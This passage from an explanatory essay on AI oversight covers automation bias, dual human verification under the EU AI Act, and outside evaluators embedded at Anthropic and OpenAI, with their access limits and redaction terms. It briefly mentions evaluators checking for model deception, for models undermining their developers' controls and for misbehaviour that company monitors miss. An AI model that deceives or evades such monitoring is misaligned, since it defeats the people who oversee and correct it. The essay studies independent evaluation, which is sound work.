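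Teaching people about automation bias is a weak remedy for false passes, since Skitka's lesson on it did not reduce errors of omission. Mitchell and colleagues also object that oversight rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could do it at each decision.

Article 14 usually requires at least two people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. If each person catches half of the false matches and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. If the same convincing matches fool both, they still catch only 50%. Such shared errors are a real danger because both people know that the system has reported a match.

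The Act would not cover most of the reviews discussed here, because ordinary coding agents and proof checkers aren't high-risk systems under its definitions.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their safety work from within. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR would have employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with much the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

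METR has challenged Anthropic's risk reporting instead of just signing off on it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used the private version of the same report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

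METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, so readers can at least know that they are relying on its judgment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. A team that size can test a few of a company's main claims, but it can't review everyone's work.

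A month before Anthropic's announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close socially to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. An evaluator that can publish a refusal can still judge independently, but the threat of losing access could make it hesitate to refuse. METR's criticism of the February report shows that its closeness to Anthropic doesn't always prevent independent judgment, but one or two cases can't show more than that. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, which removes one obvious reason to be lenient.

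OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under the pilot appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

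The terms differ between assessors, and so does what the public can learn from them:

- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it explains that OpenAI approves its staff and decides on its requests for more access, but that it will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
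- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test specific claims, such as that training doesn't encourage models to undermine their developers' controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined.
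- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

METR's assignment comes closest to measuring a conditional catch rate, because METR looks for what the existing checks miss. Goodfire may make the models safer, but outsiders have little reason to treat its involvement as an approval. The public will learn nothing from Transluce's silence about internal-only models, because Transluce would have to stay silent whether it found them safe or dangerous. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so only that committee will receive any independent judgment about those models.

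Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot, warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A company's board could test the evaluators the way airports test screeners. It could put a claim with a known flaw into the safety documents without telling the evaluation team, and see whether they reject it.
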